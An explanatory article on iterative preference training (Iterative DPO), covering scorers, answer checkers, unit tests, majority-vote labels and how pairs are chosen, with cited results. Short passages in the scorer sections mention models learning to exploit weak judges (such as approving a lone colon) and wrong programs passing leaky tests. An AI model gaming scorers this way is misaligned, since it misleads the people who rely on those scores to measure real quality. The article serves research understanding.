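# Training language models on their own best and worst responses, round after round

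## What one round of training consists of

Iterative preference training improves a language model using its own responses. The model generates several responses to each of many prompts, and a scoring procedure rates them. The best and worst responses to each prompt form a pair, and training makes the best one more probable relative to the worst. The updated model then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is called Iterative DPO, after direct preference optimization, the rule that updates the model from these pairs.

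The method is part of post-training, which turns a model trained to predict internet text into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds of optimization. Instruction fine-tuning on example answers teaches format and basic instruction-following. Preference fine-tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises performance in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Iterative DPO developed as a form of preference fine-tuning, but it can also be used with pairs of correct and incorrect proofs.

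### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any text that has followed it so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, which is the reinforcement learning term for anything that maps a situation to probabilities over actions.

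Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole response is a product. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, write

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x).$$

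A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability of about −4.6. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long. If each token has probability 0.7, a 200-token response has a probability of roughly $10^{-31}$, so people work with the sum of the logarithms instead. No term in that sum is above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality.

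The same prompt can yield different responses because the program draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network outputs a number $s_i$ for each token $i$, and the probability of sampling that token is proportional to $\exp(s_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. The probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.7, and two thirds and one third at temperature 2. Near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, so all the samples for a prompt are identical and there is nothing to rank. People who build preference pairs therefore sample at a moderate temperature. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), for example, reports using 0.8 in its experiments with repeated DPO.

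### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and the policy generates four responses, the same number as in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

A scorer then gives each response a number. The scorer might be a reward model, a separate network trained on human preference labels to output a single score, or it might be a language model instructed to grade responses. Here it is a reward model, and its scores have arbitrary units.

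| Response | What it contains | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starch recrystallizes faster in the cold; suggests freezing the loaf | 2.1 | chosen |
| B | Correct cause, no explanation | 1.3 | dropped |
| C | Blames lost moisture and invents a statistic | −0.9 | rejected |
| D | Correct cause, buried in a digression | 0.4 | dropped |

A and C form the preference pair. The usual labels for the two, "chosen" and "rejected", are relative, so the least poor of four poor responses would still be the chosen one. One drawback of the method is that it leaves half of the generated text unused.

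Training also needs a reference model, a frozen copy that serves as the baseline for measuring change. In most versions, it is a copy of the policy as it stood when the round began. Suppose the reference assigns a log-probability of −140 to A and −135 to C, so the rejected response starts out more likely. The policy starts as an exact copy and assigns the same values. Each training step computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts the weights to raise A's log-probability relative to C's. After several steps, the policy might assign −138 to A and −139 to C. A has gained 2 and C has lost 4, so the odds of A against C have risen by a factor of $e^6$, about 400. The loss depends on these changes from the reference, so C's higher starting probability does not count against A. In practice, no single pair moves the weights this far, because each step averages over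 a batch of pairs from different prompts and shifts the policy a little on all of them.

Some prompts produce no pair. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and the scorer is a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all four answers are correct, they get the same score, so there is no best or worst response and the prompt drops out of the round. The same happens if all four are wrong. Reward models seldom produce ties because their scores are finely graded, whereas a judge that awards whole points from 0 to 5 often does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes an early self-scoring system that used such a judge and also discarded pairs with equal scores.

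### The algorithm

Before the first round, an engineer needs a policy that can already follow instructions, a set of prompts without answers, and a scorer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. **Freeze a reference.** In: the current policy. Out: a copy whose weights stay fixed for the rest of the round.
2. **Sample.** In: the prompts and the current policy. Out: $N$ responses to each prompt.
3. **Score.** In: each prompt with its responses. Out: one number per response.
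4. **Pair.** In: the responses and their scores. Out: a list of triples (prompt, highest-scoring response, lowest-scoring response), without the prompts whose scores all tie.
5. **Train.** In: the triples, the policy and the reference. Out: a policy with new weights.
6. **Repeat.** The new policy goes back to step 1, usually with fresh prompts.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) give pseudocode for nearly this procedure in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They add one step at the start, running ordinary DPO on an existing preference dataset, so the policy has already had some preference training before round one. They draw eight responses per prompt and cap training at 1,200 steps. Xu and colleagues used 20,000 unlabeled prompts, which gave 80,000 responses and at most 20,000 new pairs. They report that a typical fine-tuning run took under three hours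 on up to sixteen A100 GPUs. A round therefore takes a modest amount of compute by the standards of the field, at least for models of around seven billion parameters.

Published versions share a name but differ in procedure. *AIPO* (2024) describes the common arrangement, in which each iteration samples from the latest weights and updates the reference. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the improved model supplied the new responses, but training in the second iteration restarted from the earlier instruction-tuned weights and used both the original human pairs and the new ones. The version in *REBEL* (2024) draws only two responses per prompt, so choosing the best and worst just means comparing the two.

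### Where the method came from

Most parts of a training round come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its outputs scored higher on the reward model. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

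Iterative DPO keeps two features of this pipeline: the reference model and repetition. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. Ouyang and colleagues note that the process can be repeated by collecting more comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy, although most of their own comparison data came from the earlier supervised models.

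PPO required a lot of memory and computation, though. According to Wang and colleagues, it holds four models in memory (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward) and generates new text throughout training. In 2023 two groups simplified it in different ways.

Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the sampling but dropped the reinforcement learning. Their method, ReST, starts with a Grow step, in which the policy generates a large batch of responses. Several Improve steps follow, in which the policy trains by ordinary imitation on only the responses that score above a threshold, which rises with each Improve step. The cycle can then repeat. On a German-to-English translation benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 with a second Grow step. Some rise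 was expected because the same kind of reward model did both the filtering and the scoring, but human raters also judged ReST's translations better than the supervised baseline's. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the method further, filtering and fine-tuning only once per batch, and applied it to mathematics and code.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under a standard model of how people choose between two options, a policy can be trained directly on preference pairs. Their method keeps the reference model but needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In their outline, the first step is to sample two completions per prompt from the reference model and have people label the better one, and the second is to minimize the DPO loss on that fixed dataset. They expected that in practice people would rather reuse public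 preference datasets, where the responses may come from a different model.

In December 2023, Xu and colleagues at Meta ran DPO in a loop of sampling, scoring and retraining. They did so to give a fair comparison with their main proposal, a different loss called the Pairwise Cringe Loss. They point out that the original DPO paper did not prescribe iteration, and they found that a second pass helped. They credit the idea of iterating to the first Cringe Loss paper, from 2022, and name ReST as a later example. Xiong and colleagues published a theoretical treatment of iterated DPO at about the same time as Xu's paper. The loop has since become routine, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that widely used open-source software such as Hugging Face's TRL library implements it.

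### Why contrast, when one could imitate the best response

ReST shows that a model can improve by imitating its own good samples. The reason to add bad samples is that imitation doesn't teach the model what to avoid. Xu and colleagues make this point about positive examples in general, and the survey by Wang and colleagues makes it precise. They write the update of every post-training method as a sum over tokens, each with a coefficient that sets whether training pushes that token's probability up or down, and how strongly. When a method trains only on correct samples, the coefficient is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Response C in the bread example would therefore add nothing to the update, however bad it was.

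Imitating A lowers C's probability only indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making A more probable makes other responses less probable, but nothing targets C in particular. Imitation also reinforces everything in A, including habits it shares with C. If both responses open with "Great question!", imitating A makes that opening more probable. In a DPO pair, the contributions of an identical opening cancel, so the training signal comes from the text starting where the two responses first differ.

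The argument is good but not conclusive. Making some text less likely makes other text more likely, and that text may be worse. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier argument that simply penalizing unwanted tokens can raise the probability of rare or low-quality ones, and they designed their loss to make a plausible alternative more likely for each token it makes less likely. Imitation is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. When Gulcehre and colleagues tried several more elaborate losses inside ReST, plain imitation of the filtered samples did best. None of those losses contrasted the best and worst responses as DPO does, so the result is only indirect evidence.

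### The scorer and the loss are separate choices

Who scores the responses and how training uses the pair are separate questions, but discussions of these methods often confuse them, partly because of the methods' names. DPO is famous for removing the reward model, but it removes it only from the training step, and something still has to decide which of the new responses is best. In Iterative DPO this is usually a reward model, and Xu and colleagues' loop used an ordinary one. The name "self-rewarding" describes the scorer (the policy itself) but does not specify the loss. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) lists a human annotator, a reward model and a model-based judge as the usual ways of labeling samples from one model, and labels from any of them can be used with the same loss.

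Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, with the loop above twice, once using a separately trained reward model as the scorer and once using a score computed from the DPO-trained policy's own probabilities. Both runs began at a length-corrected win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of instruction-following. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.86% with the separate reward model and 11.13% with the policy's own score. The gap is under three points, for one small model on one benchmark, but the runs used the same loss and differed only in the scorer.

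*REBEL* keeps the scorer fixed and changes the loss. Its proposed method trains the policy to match the difference between the two responses' rewards, while its baseline, Iterative DPO, uses only which response won. Iterative DPO therefore gets the same training signal from a pair of responses whether their scores are 2.1 and −0.9 or 2.1 and 2.0.

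## Scoring the responses with reward models and answer checks

Iterative DPO uses only which response won, so its scorer only needs to rank better responses above worse ones. A reward model that rated every response to a prompt one point too low would produce the same pairs as an accurate one. Scoring errors do harm only when they reverse the order of two responses or create a difference between two equally good ones.

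The table below lists five common scorers. Four are entirely separate from the policy. The fifth, agreement among samples, uses the policy's answers but does not use the policy to grade them.

| Scorer | Cost | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Preference labels and a training run, then one pass of the network per response | The whole response, reduced to one number without reasons |
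| Stronger judge model | No training, but the judge reads every response and usually writes out a verdict | The whole response, plus a reference answer if there is one |
| Known answer | One correct answer per question; the comparison costs almost nothing | The final answer only |
| Unit tests | A set of tests per problem and a safe place to run code | The program's output on the tested inputs |
| Agreement among samples | Several samples per question, which the round generates anyway | How often the final answers match |

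### Reward models and judges

A reward model can score any text, even when the prompt has no correct answer, so it is the usual scorer for general instruction-following. Its errors depend on its training data and are hard to predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, cites a mathematical reward model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Such a strict pass mark matters less in best-versus-worst pairing, which uses only the order of the scores within a group of responses.

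Benchmark scores are a weak guide to which reward model will train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy in training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

A judge can follow a rubric, read the reasoning and recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, but judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they check mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a judge with a rule-based checker on 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, while the checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right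 ones. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, a weakness that a model can learn to exploit during training.

A judge's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. In *R-Align* (2026), judges' accuracy on one preference benchmark correlated only weakly (r = 0.366) with the quality of the policies trained on their verdicts. Most of those judges scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Still, the result fits one that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which a far more accurate answer checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

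### Known answers and unit tests

To compare a response with a known answer, a program extracts the final answer from an agreed place, converts it to a standard form and checks for a match. This takes little compute, and an answer that passes is almost always correct. The common error is rejecting a right answer because of its notation. In one of the 500 answers above, the model wrote 0.028672 and the checker marked it wrong because the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625.

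*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tests rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. The checkers accepted 78% of the correct answers on a hard mathematics dataset and fewer than 60% on general science. They also did worse on stronger models, because the questions that only those models can solve tend to have complicated answers. A checker that works well in round one may therefore work less well in later rounds, as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers.

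A judge can correctly accept some of these answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify than plain numbers. But a judge can also be too lenient. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct. That paper lets the rule-based check decide correctness and uses a model's scores only for finer distinctions.

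A false rejection does more harm in preference training than in imitation, where it only loses an example. The wrongly rejected response can become the rejected half of a pair, and the update then makes a correct response less likely. If the chosen response ends in 448/15625 and the rejected one in the equal value 0.028672, the model learns to prefer fractions but learns nothing about probability.

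Unit tests are the equivalent for code. Each test supplies an input and the expected output, and a program passes if its output matches. When tests err, they usually accept a wrong program, because they cover few of the possible inputs. For example, a faulty function for finding the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at zero. It would pass every test whose list includes a positive number and fail only when all the numbers are negative, as in [−3, −1].

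*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) traces such errors through a training run. Of the programs that earned a reward, 8.82% passed the tests in use but failed a more thorough set. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest included acceptable programs that the thorough tests had wrongly failed. So roughly 4% of the rewarded programs were wrong, which is tolerable, but gaps in the tests can be much larger on realistic tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which wrong repairs passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

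### Training on right and wrong reasoning

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added answer checks to the loop. Earlier versions of Iterative DPO had improved general instruction-following but did little for reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. In the new method, the policy writes out its reasoning and then a final answer, and a response scores 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Each training pair combines a correct response with an incorrect one. The score depends only on the final answer, although the policy is trained on all of the reasoning too.

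With only two possible scores, many responses tie for best and many for worst, so the method makes more than one pair per question. It takes the next correct response and the next incorrect response for each pair, returning to the start of either list when it runs out, until it has a set number of pairs.

The loss adds a second term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{|y^{+}|},$$

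where $y^{+}$ is the chosen response, $|y^{+}|$ is its length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term, which was 1 throughout. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, and it directly rewards making the chosen response more probable.

All the experiments started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. They covered the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

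| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Pairs per question | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Pairs per round | 55,000–60,000 | about 75,000 | 20,000, then 11,000, then 5,000 |
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Pang and colleagues used the same questions in every round. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds, then raised it to 1.3 for GSM8K and ARC and to 1.0 for MATH, hoping to keep getting enough wrong answers from the improved model. The table below gives test accuracy in percent, with two alternatives to the first round at the bottom.

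| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |
| Round 1 without the NLL term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Imitating the chosen responses only | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |

The first round brought most of the gain on every benchmark, and the fourth added half a point on GSM8K. A second round helped more than extra data from the original model. Doubling the number of pairs in round one gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while two rounds gave 78.0%. Taking a majority vote over 32 samples at test time raised the final GSM8K score to 88.7%, compared with 70.7% for the original model with the same voting.

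The paper's most informative experiment is the ablation that removes the NLL term. Without the term, DPO did worse than imitating the correct responses on GSM8K and MATH. With it, the method beat imitation by 8 points on GSM8K and by about 1 point on MATH. On ARC-Challenge, DPO already beat imitation, and the NLL term added 2 points. Imitating first and then running DPO without the term still fell short of DPO with the term, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K, 10.5% on MATH and 83.5% on ARC-Challenge. Pang and colleagues observed that without the term, the probability of the chosen responses fell during GSM8K training. They tested only one starting model and leave open whether the term would matter for responses sampled from a different model.

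The scores are only of historical interest. Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model released the same year and a tenth of the size, scored 85.6% on GSM8K before any preference training.

### Checks built from the model's own samples

Pang and colleagues needed a correct answer for every training question. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces those correct answers with answers and tests generated by language models. It treats a mathematics question as a unit test with no input and one expected output, so the same method works for mathematics and code.

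For mathematics, the policy answers each question ten or sixteen times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The procedure for code has three steps.

1. A general language model writes about ten test inputs for the problem.
2. The policy writes several programs.
3. Every program runs on every input, and the most common output for an input becomes its expected output.

Some of the resulting tests are wrong, so a good program may fail a few of them. Jiao and colleagues therefore required the chosen program to pass at least half of the tests and to beat the rejected program's pass rate by more than 40 or 60 percentage points, depending on the setting. They also made pairs from partial solutions, scoring each by how often the policy could complete it successfully. A variant creates the answers and expected outputs from GPT-4o's solutions instead of the policy's.

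In mathematics, most of the gain came from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning Mathstral-7B on GPT-4o's solutions raised its MATH score from 58.3% to 61.4%, and a round of preference training with GPT-4o's answers as labels raised it to 66.7%. Three more rounds with majority-vote labels gave 67.8%, 68.6% and 68.2%. Running a majority-vote round before the GPT-4o round gave a lower score, 65.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gained more steadily from its own labels, going from 55.0% to 57.8% over five rounds, each with new questions.

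Jiao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that solved 15.4% of the problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises. One round of training with the benchmark's own tests raised this to 16.9%. Using tests built from the policy's samples instead raised it to 17.4%, even though only 62.7% of those tests agreed with a known correct program. They credit the number of tests, about ten per problem compared with about five in the original set, because more tests catch more wrong programs. When they cut the self-built tests to match the original number, the score fell to 14.8%, below the starting point.

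Half a point is a small margin, so it is safer to say that the self-built tests did about as well as the real ones. GPT-4o or another outside model wrote the inputs, so the tests were only partly self-built. When GPT-4o's programs also supplied the expected outputs, 82.4% of the tests were valid and the first round reached 17.9%.

### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote measures how often the policy gives an answer, and this is only a proxy for whether the answer is right. Suppose the question is "A cyclist rides to a village at 10 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. What is her average speed?" The correct answer is 15 km/h, because she spends three times as long on the slow leg. The tempting answer is 20, the midpoint of the two speeds. Eight samples might come out like this:

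| Final answer | Samples | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 | no |
| 15 km/h | 2 | yes |
| 25 km/h | 1 | no |

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) chooses a response with the most common answer and rejects one with the least common answer, provided the most common answer's share of the votes exceeds a threshold. Here the chosen response would have the answer 20, the rejected one would have 25, and the two correct responses would not be used. If the rejected response were picked at random from those outside the majority, it would be a correct one two times out of three. A threshold of half the votes would not exclude this problem, because the wrong answer, 20, has 62.5% of them.

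Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the policy's most frequent answer, even when that answer is wrong. If each sample has a 60% chance of answering 20 and a 30% chance of answering 15, a vote among 64 samples picks 20 more than 99% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, training on a majority-vote reward drives the policy toward its most frequent answer whether or not that answer is correct. The majority is wrong more often on harder questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and on 73% of those in the harder AIME 2024 competition. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 3-billion-parameter model, after long training on majority votes, answered 0 to two unrelated science questions. Its reasoning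 had reached the correct answer both times, but every sample ended in 0, so each one earned the full reward.

Even so, training on majority votes often works, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with the average for its prompt. Each update combines many prompts, and at the batch sizes they examined, a prompt contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. Wrong labels therefore do lasting damage only if they push the model in a common direction. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, but the update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of them. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random left the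 direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that depended on response length ruined it.

This result is encouraging, but it may not carry over fully to best-versus-worst pairs. Gupta and Joshi cite a GRPO-style experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because most wrong samples also disagreed with the wrong label and so correctly received no reward. Preference pairs lack this protection because the chosen response always has the majority answer, so a wrong label always means a wrong response is chosen. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on true labels still gave better results.

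### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer check doesn't test the reasoning that led to the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the failures of a model trained only on final answers. Sometimes the model's reasoning breaks down but it states the correct answer anyway, which the paper calls a miracle step. In other cases an error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value.

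Multiple-choice questions make this much more common. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits a policy's success rate into the probability of reaching the correct answer by reasoning and the probability of reaching it any other way. Suppose a policy reaches the answer by reasoning in 20% of its samples and guesses among four options in the rest. Its success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so half of its correct responses are lucky. A pair with a lucky chosen response rewards bad reasoning, and the NLL term also makes that reasoning more probable. Pang and colleagues recognized the problem on ARC-Challenge, where a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, but they still saw gains in every round. A lucky guess is no worse than the wrong guess it is paired with, so such pairs may mostly add noise, at least while sound reasoning succeeds more often than guessing.

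One remedy is to have a model check the reasoning as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to read each solution three times. If each reading passes 20% of flawed solutions and the errors are independent, only 0.8% pass all three. But assuming independence is probably too optimistic. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

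### How many prompts yield a pair

As with the 17 times 6 example, a prompt needs at least one right and one wrong sample to yield a pair. If each of $N$ samples is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, they are all correct with probability $p^N$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the prompt is usable is therefore

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that eight independent samples include both a correct and an incorrect response is $1 - 0.1^8 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1 - p$, so a question that the policy nearly always gets right is as likely to yield no correct-incorrect pair for training as one it nearly always gets wrong.

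| Success rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.83 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The wording of the prompt can determine whether training is possible. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about one billion parameters answered only 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly without worked examples in the prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight responses would be entirely wrong, and 6,400 groups would yield about 40 usable ones. Including three examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would be usable.

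That 80% assumes that every question is equally hard. A pool with an average success rate of one half could instead consist entirely of questions the policy always solves and questions it never solves, and none of them would be usable. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, measured the usable share directly during GRPO training, which also learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. With eight samples per mathematics problem, 45.8% of groups were mixed for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

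The ARC-Challenge experiment shows the same effect. If the model had a 78% success rate on every question, about its overall accuracy before training, nearly all questions would get both right and wrong answers in 30 samples. But the first round produced only about 20,000 pairs. At 20 pairs per question, those came from roughly 1,000 of the 7,700 training questions, and the 5,000 pairs in round three came from about 250. Pang and colleagues attribute the decline to questions on which the improved model no longer gave any wrong answers. On GSM8K, they added the human-written solution to the correct responses so that a question with 30 wrong answers could still form a pair.

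Checker errors distort these numbers. Suppose the policy always answers a question correctly and the checker rejects one correct answer in ten at random. The question should produce no pairs, but its apparent success rate is 0.9, so eight samples produce a pair 57% of the time, and both responses in that pair are correct. Real errors are spread less evenly across questions. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, so the checker is more likely to accept or reject all eight together.

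Jiao and colleagues say their gains leveled off partly because the supply of moderately hard questions shrank. The model stops getting easy questions wrong and never gets the hardest ones right, so it gets no help with the problems it cannot solve. With Llama-3.1-8B, they addressed this by adding about 160,000 new questions each round. This was practical because they used majority-vote labels, which required no human answers. They could not do the same for code because they could not find enough good problems.

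## Choosing which two responses to contrast

Eight responses with different scores can form 28 pairs, and best-versus-worst pairing keeps only the one with the widest gap. How extreme that pair is depends on how many responses the policy writes. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from the mean. For the highest of $N$ scores to equal $z$, one sample must score $z$ and the other $N-1$ must score less. The expected maximum is therefore

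$$N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single sample scores below $z$. The distribution is symmetric, so the expected minimum lies equally far below the mean.

| Samples per prompt | Expected best score | Expected worst score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 |
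| 20 | 1.87 | −1.87 | 3.73 |
| 200 | 2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 |

Going from 5 samples to 200 means generating 40 times as many responses, but it widens the gap between the best and worst by a factor of only 2.4. It also makes the pair less typical of what the policy writes. The policy produces a response as bad as the worst of 200 only about once in 200 attempts, so training it to do so less often may do little to improve the other 199.

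### Selection favors scoring errors

A score reflects both the quality of a response and the scorer's error, so the response with the highest score tends to be both good and lucky. Write the score as $s = q + e$, with quality $q$ and error $e$ independent, normal and measured from their means. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s.$$

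If quality and scoring error have equal variance, only half of the highest-scoring response's apparent advantage is real, on average. If each has a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest-scoring of five responses then scores 1.64 above the mean on average, but its quality is only 0.82 above. The highest-scoring of 200 scores 3.88 above the mean, and its quality is 1.94 above. The lowest-scoring response is likewise only half as far below the mean in quality as in score.

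DPO ignores the size of the scores, so this exaggeration does no harm by itself. A pair does harm if the worse response has the higher score, but pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes this less likely. Under the same assumptions, and at the average gap, the lower-scoring response is actually better about 21% of the time with two samples, 5% with five, and almost never with 200.

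Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, as Wilson and colleagues found with majority votes. If a reward model overrates bulleted lists, the chosen responses will contain more lists than the rejected ones across thousands of prompts, and the policy will learn to write lists along with whatever makes a response good.

Rare flaws also matter more as $N$ grows. Suppose one response in 100 contains something the scorer badly overrates, such as an invented citation. A set of five responses has about a 5% chance of including at least one such response, and a set of 200 has about an 87% chance. The flawed response is likely to get the highest score in its set, so with 200 samples, flawed responses could be chosen as the best in most pairs.

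### What happened with 200 samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how well best-versus-worst pairing works as $N$ grows in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They started from four models: the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the base versions of both after fine-tuning on chat data. A reward model scored the responses, and they trained each of the four models for one round of DPO. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.

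Drawing more samples per prompt soon stopped helping. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.75% before training. After one round, it scored 31.86% with two samples per prompt, 45.23% with five and 46.88% with 20, but only 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. As the number of samples grew, the instruct version of Mistral improved slightly and then declined, while the Llama base model went up and down without a trend.

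Xiao and colleagues tested which half of the pair was responsible by drawing 200 responses per prompt and selecting seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, and training four models on each kind of pair produced 84 policies.

The best pair was usually a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave 48.18%, about 3 points more than pairing the best and worst of five samples and 5 points more than pairing the best and worst of 200. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.63%, because a model trained with DPO learns little from two similar responses. None of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

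A further experiment with 400 samples per prompt shows how much the choice of each response in the pair matters. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| One deviation below | 48.27 | 48.41 |
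| Mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
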